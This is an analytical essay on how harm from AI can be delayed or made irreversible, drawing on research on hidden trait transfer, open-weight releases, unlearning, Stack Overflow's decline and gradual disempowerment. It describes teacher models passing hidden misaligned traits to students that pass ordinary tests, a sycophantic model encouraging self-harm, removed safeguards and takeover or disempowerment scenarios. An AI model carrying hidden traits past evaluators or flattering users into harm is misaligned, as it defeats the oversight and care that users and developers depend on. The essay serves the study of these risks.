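The hormone DES harmed the daughters of the women who took it. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is a teacher model whose trait comes from temporary instructions. Liu and colleagues' Qwen model gave no misaligned answers without those instructions, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Its student gave misaligned answers 29.5 percent of the time, also without them. A safety guarantee that covered only the original model would have remained true despite the student's misalignment.

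The match is weaker when the teacher has the trait permanently, because a tester could then find it in the teacher.

The biggest difference is that a developer can test the student before anyone uses it and discard it if it fails. Doctors had no such chance with the DES daughters, who were exposed before birth. A student also has its trait as soon as training ends, so the delay lasts only as long as it takes to build the next model. Developers can remove much of the danger by testing every new model from scratch rather than relying on its predecessor's results.

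But testers have to know what to look for. Researchers knew to test for a preference for owls because they had given it to the teacher themselves. Egan and colleagues have developed a method for finding a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have the suspect teacher write several unrelated datasets, then train a separate copy of the same base model on each. The abilities the copies learn should vary with the dataset, but a hidden trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree.

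The method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose four datasets move the copies by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6, 6 and 10 in the direction of some ability. The average change in ability is six times larger, but after dividing by the variance, the trait scores 200 and the ability 0.75. The researchers can then exaggerate the trait's direction until the model brings up the trait in unrelated conversations.

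Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent than any ability and isn't needed for the tasks. So far they have recovered animal preferences in Qwen. A tendency to cut corners when writing code might be harder to find, because it could vary with the amount of code in each dataset, just as an ability would.

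## Which AI releases cannot be undone?

A developer who finds a hidden trait in a new model can discard the model, but only while nobody else has a copy. After that, the copies remain even if the developer stops distributing it, just as chlorofluorocarbons stayed in the air after most factories stopped making them. AI-written text, AI-written code and organizations' reliance on AI services can also outlast a decision to stop. Undoing each would take different work by different people:

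| What remains | What someone would have to remove | Who could do it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded models | Every copy, including altered versions | Each person who has one | Copies keep working, but may matter less as better models and defenses arrive |
| AI-written text | Errors in published work and in training sets that include it | Publishers, archives and AI developers | Errors stay in the archives, and newer models may repeat them |
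| AI-written code | Faulty code in every system that runs it | Whoever maintains each system | Faults last until someone replaces the software |
| Reliance on a service | The need for it, by restoring skills or finding a substitute | Each organization | Reliance lasts as long as the service does |

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on its owner's computers, and users send it requests. The owner can change or withdraw it for everyone within a day, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. Anyone can download the weights, or parameters, of an open-weight model and run it themselves.

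In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one was too sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not undo the release of gpt-oss-120b in this way. People were downloading that open-weight model more than 3 million times a month.

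Websites that distribute model files can delete them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stops many casual users but not a determined person, who can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. People can also remove the safeguards on released weights.

Even some open-weight developers accept that a release cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It notes that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released.

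They recommend releasing models in stages, and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested it first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could change its mind until it released the weights in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged the model's safeguards too weak. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so they are not neutral. But even if Z.AI had agreed with them, it could only have improved the next version.

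Owners can withdraw a hosted model only if nobody has stolen its weights. As of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers.

### How long closed models stay ahead

Withdrawing a hosted model removes a capability from public use only until an open-weight model matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,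 was 177 days behind.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two groups used different tests and models, so the higher October figure does not mean that the gap widened.

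Anthropic could therefore switch off Claude Fable 5.1, but anyone with enough computing power could still run a model with about the same overall score. Raschka cautions that companies may have had private models before these dates.

Some developers use this overlap to argue that a particular release does little harm. Tse and colleagues reason that an open model's marginal risk (the risk it adds) is minimal if the model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. That is sensible for a single release, but each release raises the baseline for judging the next one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. If each release raised total risk by 5 percent, for example, 15 irreversible releases would slightly more than double it.

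### Do old models stop mattering?

A common reply is that released models matter less as they age, because their weights stay the same while defenses improve and most people move on to better models. Obsolescence would then act as a form of decay, reducing the harm that surviving copies can do.

Evidence from cybersecurity partly supports this reply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to anyone. By then, defenders had a head start, and an old model cannot exploit a flaw on a computer where someone has already fixed it.

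An AI model can keep gaining new targets after its release, because each new software fix can reveal a flaw that did not exist, or that nobody knew about, when the model came out. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Software makers could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner.

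The burden equation from the first section describes both situations. Suppose that 100 exploitable flaws exist when a model comes out, and that defenders eliminate 10 percent of those remaining each month. If no new flaws appeared, about 48 would remain after seven months and 28 after a year. If five new ones appeared each month, the number would level off at 50, because defenders would then eliminate five a month too. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a model can lose some of its power to do harm without losing all of it.

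Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, reconsidered their cyber risks after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now fixing software. He also expects the number of discovered vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before leveling off.

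Obsolescence offers much less protection when the target of an old model cannot be patched. People have altered open-weight image models to produce synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Casper and colleagues report that these altered models have become the most common tools for making it. A better image model does not make the old ones less harmful, because they can already produce this material well enough.

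Biological weapons may be another exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers have an advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, manufacture and give to people. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen might therefore stay dangerous long after better models had replaced it for every other use.

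### Irreversible harm can be immediate

An irreversible release can cause immediate harm. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox as soon as people had downloaded it, and a tester could have discovered this before release. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, however, might take months to notice, even though the company could withdraw the chatbot in a day.

A longer trial can reveal a delayed harm, but it reveals little more about a model that is dangerous on its first day. Preventing immediate harm depends on whether the developer acts on the trial's results before publishing the weights.

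Harm can also be delayed because a released model stays available and people keep finding new uses for it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test the altered versions that others might make as well as the model they plan to release. This would catch some later harms, but no one can test a model on software that hasn't been written yet, so a model could pass every test at release and still become dangerous later.

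### A nonsense phrase that lasted

Errors in text can persist too. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from two 1950s papers into AI models. The papers were printed in columns, and when someone digitized them, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

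The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. It was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues asked language models to complete passages from the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, as the most likely source. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced the phrase.

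Publishers were slow to correct the phrase. A Russian chemist noticed it in a Springer Nature paper in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, and the publisher retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but eventually issued a correction.

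The error clearly lasted, but AI's part in spreading it is less certain. A mistranslation could produce the phrase without AI, and the scanning explanation began as a guess by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. The models may also have memorized the faulty scan, and would then complete those passages with the phrase but rarely use it elsewhere. No one appears to have been harmed. The case is useful mainly because the phrase is odd enough that anyone can search for it. A plausible wrong number would be far harder to trace.

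Even this phrase is awkward to remove. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every page containing it would also delete the articles explaining the mistake.

AI-written text in general has no such marker, and it is now common. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) describes an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Their method cannot distinguish a paper whose grammar AI corrected from one whose discussion section AI wrote entirely. An archive that deleted all these papers would lose most of its recent research, so publishers can realistically only correct errors one by one.

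preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlights a large study of references to papers that do not exist. An editor can catch such references by looking them up. A false statement with a real reference is harder to catch because it takes an expert, and until someone catches it, developers may keep adding it to the training data of later models.

### Can developers make a model forget?

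Deleting a document from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the document, but this is expensive. Machine unlearning, a cheaper alternative, adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the document.

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the material it was meant to forget, then checking that it still does well on other subjects. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods give up some practicality, completeness or robustness.

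A good score on such a test can mislead. It shows that the model answers those particular questions differently, but the same information may still be accessible in another language, according to *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026). *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that high scores can create a false sense of security, because the usual questions are straightforward and people trying to extract information can ask in other ways.

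*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes recovering supposedly forgotten private information from a model's outputs without further training. It cites experiments by Deeb and Roger (2025) and others in which further training on related material restored forgotten knowledge. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning has so far obscured hazardous knowledge rather than removed it. In this respect, unlearning resembles a treatment that relieves the symptoms of poisoning but leaves the chemical in the body.

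Filtering the material out of the training data protects a model for longer than adding defenses afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times as effectively, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Results vary, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information, and it cannot protect models that people have already downloaded.

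Better unlearning methods would not make an open-weight release reversible either. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a hosted model, every user gets the changed version, but the old version of an open-weight model would still be available. Unlearning therefore works best on models that the developer could have withdrawn anyway.

### Code and reliance

Organizations often keep software for decades. DARPA, a US research agency, is funding a project to translate programs written in C, a language from the 1970s, into Rust, a newer language that prevents many common memory errors. AI-written code could last as long, and the maintainers of a system may not know which parts a model wrote. They can repair a fault without knowing this, but someone has to find the fault first. AI may speed up these repairs, since models that write code can also look for flaws and help replace old programs.

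An open-weight model can become a component of other software. Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications use the same model, a flaw in it can make them fail together. A corrected version helps only the applications whose developers install it.

Users can remain reliant on a service even when its code has no errors. A company that has reorganized its work around a hosted model cannot restore its old way of working just by canceling its subscription, because it may have lost the staff who knew how to do the work. It has to retrain people or find another service, and it may not realize this until the service changes or closes. Some users who protested the loss of GPT-4o, for example, said they had relied on it for work or other tasks.

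The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it in a day, which limits the damage if the model is harmful but can also disrupt the work of anyone who depends on it. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model does not face a sudden withdrawal, but it has to install fixes itself and can keep using a faulty version for years.

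## Can AI do harm through slow changes in shared knowledge and institutions?

AI could harm people who never use it, by changing what their society knows or how its institutions work. This harm would develop slowly, as it did in India, where the cattle painkiller diclofenac poisoned vultures and their loss led to human deaths.

Researchers have proposed two chains of events through which AI could cause this kind of harm. In one, people ask AI instead of each other and post fewer public answers, employers hire fewer beginners, and years later there are too few experts. In the other, governments and companies use AI for work they used to need people for, and so have less reason to treat people well. Even with good evidence for the early links in a chain, we know little about whether the later ones will follow, so each link has to be checked separately.

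### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The best data on the first chain come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Programmers have taken up AI quickly. In the site's annual survey, 44 percent of developers said they used AI tools in 2023 and 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Meanwhile, the questions have almost stopped. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

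| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent figures vary a little between snapshots of the database. An earlier snapshot, reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), has 3,314 questions for December 2025. The database also omits deleted questions, and questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

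The decline began before ChatGPT was released, by which time the site had already lost nearly half its monthly questions. Many programmers blamed its unfriendly moderators. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent met an obstacle such as being closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But the number of questions fell much more slowly then, by about 15 percent a year between 2020 and 2022. At that pace, the site would have received roughly 800,000 questions in 2025, but it received 108,981.

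*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect: its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 percent relative to the others, whereas a general loss of interest in question sites should have lowered all five together. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), puts the decline at 25 percent, according to HUN-REN KRTK's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing* (2024). Posts about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used programming languages, fell by more than the average, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge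 sharing*.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the early decline, but it covers only the first months. A similar comparison would be harder today because users of the other four sites probably have AI tools too.

The effects of AI can easily be confused with those of other causes. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) points out that the number of questions had already dropped by 64 percent in the cryptocurrency slump of 2018 to 2020, and that another slump began in 2022. The site's experts had also left before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Users with the highest reputations wrote 53.5 percent of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9 percent in 2022.

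### What kind of knowledge goes missing?

A drop in new questions on Stack Overflow may not mean there is less knowledge. A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) argues that the knowledge is still there and that people have changed how they get it. The site's archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, so another question about how to write a loop would add little.

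The questions that disappeared first were mostly basic ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics that already had plenty of answers. The code in the questions also became more complex, so the shift is less likely to be an artifact of how the AI model rated difficulty.

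If Python is typical of the site, programmers asked roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and roughly 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes, but this holds only for the share of questions that are advanced, not for how many are asked.

AI presumably answered many of the missing questions, perhaps well. But *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody else can search a private chat or correct a mistake in it. The paper compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. After the release, people who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers. People who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. Askers accepted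 a smaller share of those answers than before.

Kim and colleagues projected each group's earlier trend forward and attributed the departure from it to ChatGPT. They had no comparison site, so anything else that changed in late 2022 could have contributed.

*AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study that also found experts leaving. Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Their departure may matter more than the drop in questions, because beginners can ask an AI instead, but new problems still need somebody to solve them first.

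The burden here would be the growing number of problems that someone has solved but nobody else can look up. It could stay hidden for years, because the archive still works well for older software and fails only as people move to newer tools. These studies counted posts and did not measure the harm itself, which would be programmers taking longer to solve problems or solving fewer of them.

The pattern outside programming is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite research in which Wikipedia articles lost more readers and edits if ChatGPT could produce similar text. Han and colleagues cite evidence that Reddit, where people go more for company and discussion, had no comparable decline. AI seems to be replacing reference sites more than social ones.

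### Fewer beginners

Beginners learn much of a trade by doing its simplest tasks next to someone more experienced. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, employers have less reason to hire beginners, even if they will need experts later.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this effect in American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole company, so a firm shrinking overall would not produce the result.

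Something other than AI that hit junior programmers in particular could still explain the fall in their employment. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose sharply, all around the time ChatGPT came out. A company that has hired too many people often stops recruiting beginners before it dismisses anyone.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no such disruption in Denmark. The study linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. An average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the effect on beginners is real, or at least plausible, in some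 places, but that AI had not yet disrupted work in general.

The link between less entry-level hiring and a later shortage of experts is theoretical so far. In Ide's (2025) model, automating entry-level tasks slows growth later because novices no longer pick up the unwritten knowledge that experts pass on at work. An industry that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 would not run short of people with ten years' experience until 2033. By then AI might be able to do the experts' work too. The shortage would then matter much less for output, though someone would still have to judge whether the AI was right.

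### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how helpful AI could leave a society knowing less. The model separates general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms.

People in the model work to understand their own case, and in doing so add a little to general knowledge. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit that person noticeably, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, gains mainly from fixing it. Writing up the solution would help many others but bring the programmer little.

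General knowledge also goes out of date, because the world changes. The model measures it by how uncertain people are about the current state of the world:

uncertainty next period = 1 / (1/uncertainty now + new learning) + change in the world

If people stopped learning altogether, uncertainty would rise by the same amount each period. If it started at ten times that amount, it would double after ten periods. People could easily overlook such a slow decline in knowledge if their AI gave good advice in the meantime.

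In the model, AI gives people advice about their individual cases. The advice helps immediately, so people sensibly put less effort into studying their own cases and add less to general knowledge. General knowledge also makes that effort worthwhile, so as it shrinks, people study even less.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which economists measure as an elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent drop in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues show that 4 is the critical value for collapse. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it means that only a quarter as much effort is needed to maintain it. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort only halves, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge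 keeps shrinking toward zero.

Above the critical value, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Past that threshold, general knowledge collapses from any starting point. Below the critical value, better AI still reduces general knowledge but does not cause this collapse. In both cases, people's welfare first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

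A trial that gave AI to some people and not to their neighbors would miss harm to shared knowledge, however long it ran. Both groups draw on the same knowledge and would lose it together, so the group with AI would still look better off. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare whole communities that share little knowledge with each other.

The model leads to a strange remedy, which the MIT Stone Center summarizes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let public knowledge recover, and then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Such a cap would give patients worse medical advice today to protect knowledge that later patients will need. Better sharing of human knowledge is a much easier policy to defend, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

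The result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing proteins. They also analyze a version in which AI produces some general knowledge. The same forces operate there as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human learning, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero. If AI gets good enough at research, the loss could become small, or general knowledge could grow overall.

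Another assumption is that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This would no longer hold if an AI could both understand a disease and examine the patient, because the patient might then get well without knowing anything about medicine.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces everyone each period with an identical group, so generations never overlap. Real societies have older people who keep knowledge and pass it on, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability. They would slow a collapse, but they could not prevent one indefinitely if they had nobody to teach, and the experts leaving Stack Overflow are the people who used to teach there.

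The model became famous through misinterpretations. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) lists several that spread on social media, including the claim that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. The theorem shows only that collapse follows if certain conditions hold. The most important condition concerns the elasticity, which probably varies between professions. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower in medicine, where, unlike in programming, years of compulsory training stop effort from falling too far.

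### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer chain of events that could end with people losing control of their societies. This could happen without any AI rebelling or seizing power, even if each one does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly to these systems' dependence on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence makes the systems serve them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

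Pay for work has accounted for about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would go to workers, and companies would produce more for whoever received it instead. The economy could grow quickly while this happened. In one projection that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier research, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

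Culture has similarly depended on people, because an idea that badly damaged the communities that believed it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful idea might spread even without healthy human communities to carry it.

States have had to bargain with their citizens. Governments that needed educated workers built schools, and those that needed large armies often extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. If AI provided the tax revenue and did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens, and protests would threaten it less.

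Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not make up for the failure of another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They would be safe only as long as it continued to care what they want.

In the final step, the loss of influence becomes permanent, because people would no longer have the economic or political leverage to reverse it.

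The best evidence that dependence matters comes from rentier states, which live largely off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Such states tend to be less accountable to the public. They are an imperfect real-world example of one link, because countries that depend on oil differ from others in many ways, and Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters a great deal. Many countries now adopting AI are also established democracies.

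Governments also look after many people whose labor they don't need. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet they receive generous pensions in many countries. They vote, and younger people care about them and expect to grow old too. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers still fund those pensions. Nobody has seen how a government treats its people when it needs almost none of them to work.

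*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a computer simulation of a related process, in which institutions that focus on visible crises gradually lose the ability to govern without AI. The loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people take standard precautions. These numbers follow from the equations Sahoo chose, not from measurements of real institutions, so they illustrate how a decline might unfold and are not a forecast.

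### Adding up smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. An accumulative risk builds up from harms that are not catastrophic individually, until together they pass a critical threshold. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes Kasirzadeh's example scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights together weaken a society until it collapses.

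This differs from gradual disempowerment, where institutions may keep running smoothly while serving people less and less. It is closer to the cumulative damage from doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug whose risk climbs steeply with the total dose. Oncologists can add up the milligrams a patient has received, but there is no common unit for harms as different as deepfakes and layoffs, so it is hard to say how close a society is to the threshold, or whether there is one.

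*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between delegation to AI, disempowerment, and permanent disempowerment. People who hand decisions to AI are not yet disempowered, because they may still be able to overrule or replace it. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to restore their influence. Evidence that people are delegating more to AI therefore supports the first step but tells us little about whether the others will follow.

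### Would people push back?

Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In these scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse and people watch their own decline almost passively, but history suggests they would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Skilled professionals may be better at organizing than the workers earlier machines replaced.

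He also doubts that the change would be uniform. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and countries with strong protection for workers might absorb the shock better. A loss of influence in one country would therefore not necessarily become global.

This is a serious weakness in the gradual scenarios, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers had little lasting effect. He expects conflict rather than a happy ending, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval interrupts them. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so before.

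A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so screenwriters could win concessions while studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this kind of leverage shrinks as AI improves, and by the time the harm is obvious, a strike may no longer hurt anyone. Jedlička's mechanisms could still prevent the decline if people act when they expect harm, before it is obvious, and he thinks they may.

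Citizens whom nobody wants to hire can still use their votes to demand taxes on AI profits, limits on government use of AI, or a guaranteed income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. That would make it harder for voters to control the government, but a government they can dismiss still has a strong reason to keep them satisfied. The danger is greater in countries where elections are already weak.

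Governments have corrected slow harms before, by banning diclofenac for cattle and phasing out the gases that thin the ozone layer. In both cases scientists could identify the substance responsible, and there were replacements. AI is harder to restrict because it is useful right away and each country fears falling behind the others.

Courts can enforce existing rights only if someone brings a case. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system can sue, but it is much less clear who could sue over a gradual loss of influence, or whom. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI writes and interprets more of the law, people may need AI just to understand it.

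Markets are more likely to correct the loss of expertise. If experts become scarce, their pay should rise, and more people will want to train. But training takes years, and an employer that pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor. AI companies also have a reason to pay for new human knowledge. OpenAI formed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. The number of new questions on the site has not recovered since, and PPC Land judges that there are now too few to be worth much as data.

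Markets may make people's loss of general influence worse. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions on principle could lose business to a faster competitor that did not.

### Comparing the links with the vulture case

Researchers eventually measured every main link in the diclofenac case, ending with Frank and Sudarshan's estimate of the extra human deaths. The AI chains have measurements near the beginning and mostly arguments near the end:

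| Link | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers turn to AI | Measured in surveys | People who answer may not be typical |
| They ask fewer public questions | Measured, with an estimate of ChatGPT's early effect | Other causes contributed, and the later effect is uncertain |
| Experts answer less | Measured | Experts left one site before ChatGPT |
| Employers hire fewer beginners | Measured in US payrolls | The cause is uncertain |
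| Expertise or general knowledge runs short | Modeled | AI may supply the knowledge itself |
| Governments and companies need people less | Argued | AI would have to replace most human work |
| They then serve people less | Argued from oil states, and simulated | Votes may matter more than dependence |
| People cannot regain their influence | Argued | Resistance may come early enough |

Even if AI caused the drop in both Stack Overflow questions and the hiring of beginners, that would not show that one drop caused the other. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners simply because AI does their work.

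Frank and Sudarshan could compare Indian districts that lost their vultures with districts that had never suited vultures. Researchers on AI mostly lack such a comparison, because AI tools reached almost every country within a few months and left few places without exposure. The differences in regulation that Jedlička describes could eventually provide one, if some countries restrict AI in schools or government offices and others don't.

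The lack of measurements for these links is not evidence that AI is safe. The extra deaths in India occurred in the early 2000s, and Frank and Sudarshan published their estimate of them in 2024. Anyone who had demanded proof of the last link before acting would have waited about two decades, with the vultures gone for most of that time.

### What would count against the thesis?

An argument about slow harm is hard to refute if every good year can be explained by saying the harm has not arrived yet. Kulveit and colleagues accept that wages could rise, the economy could grow rapidly and public services could improve on the way to disempowerment, so none of these would prove them wrong. They also propose measurements that could help test the argument, including labor's share of output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the balance between human and AI work in popular culture.

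Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument would fail at its first step if AI came to do much more of the work while labor's share of output stayed near 60 percent. If labor's share fell but governments kept spending as much on health and education, and kept changing policy when voters asked, governments' dependence on people would matter less than Kulveit and colleagues think. If a government handed an important task to AI and later took it back, that would be evidence against the claim that such handovers are permanent. None of this tests the argument very hard yet, because most institutions still need people.

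Researchers could test the claim about shared knowledge sooner and more easily. Programming tools released since 2023 have far fewer public questions and answers than older ones, so researchers could compare how well programmers, with and without AI, solve problems in new tools and in old ones of similar difficulty. If programmers did equally well on both, the loss of public answers would be doing little harm. If they did worse on the new tools, and the gap widened each year, the harm would have started to appear. Employers could test the other part of the claim well before current experts retire, by tracking how many people under 30 can do the job without AI.

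## Which formal guarantees miss each kind of delay?

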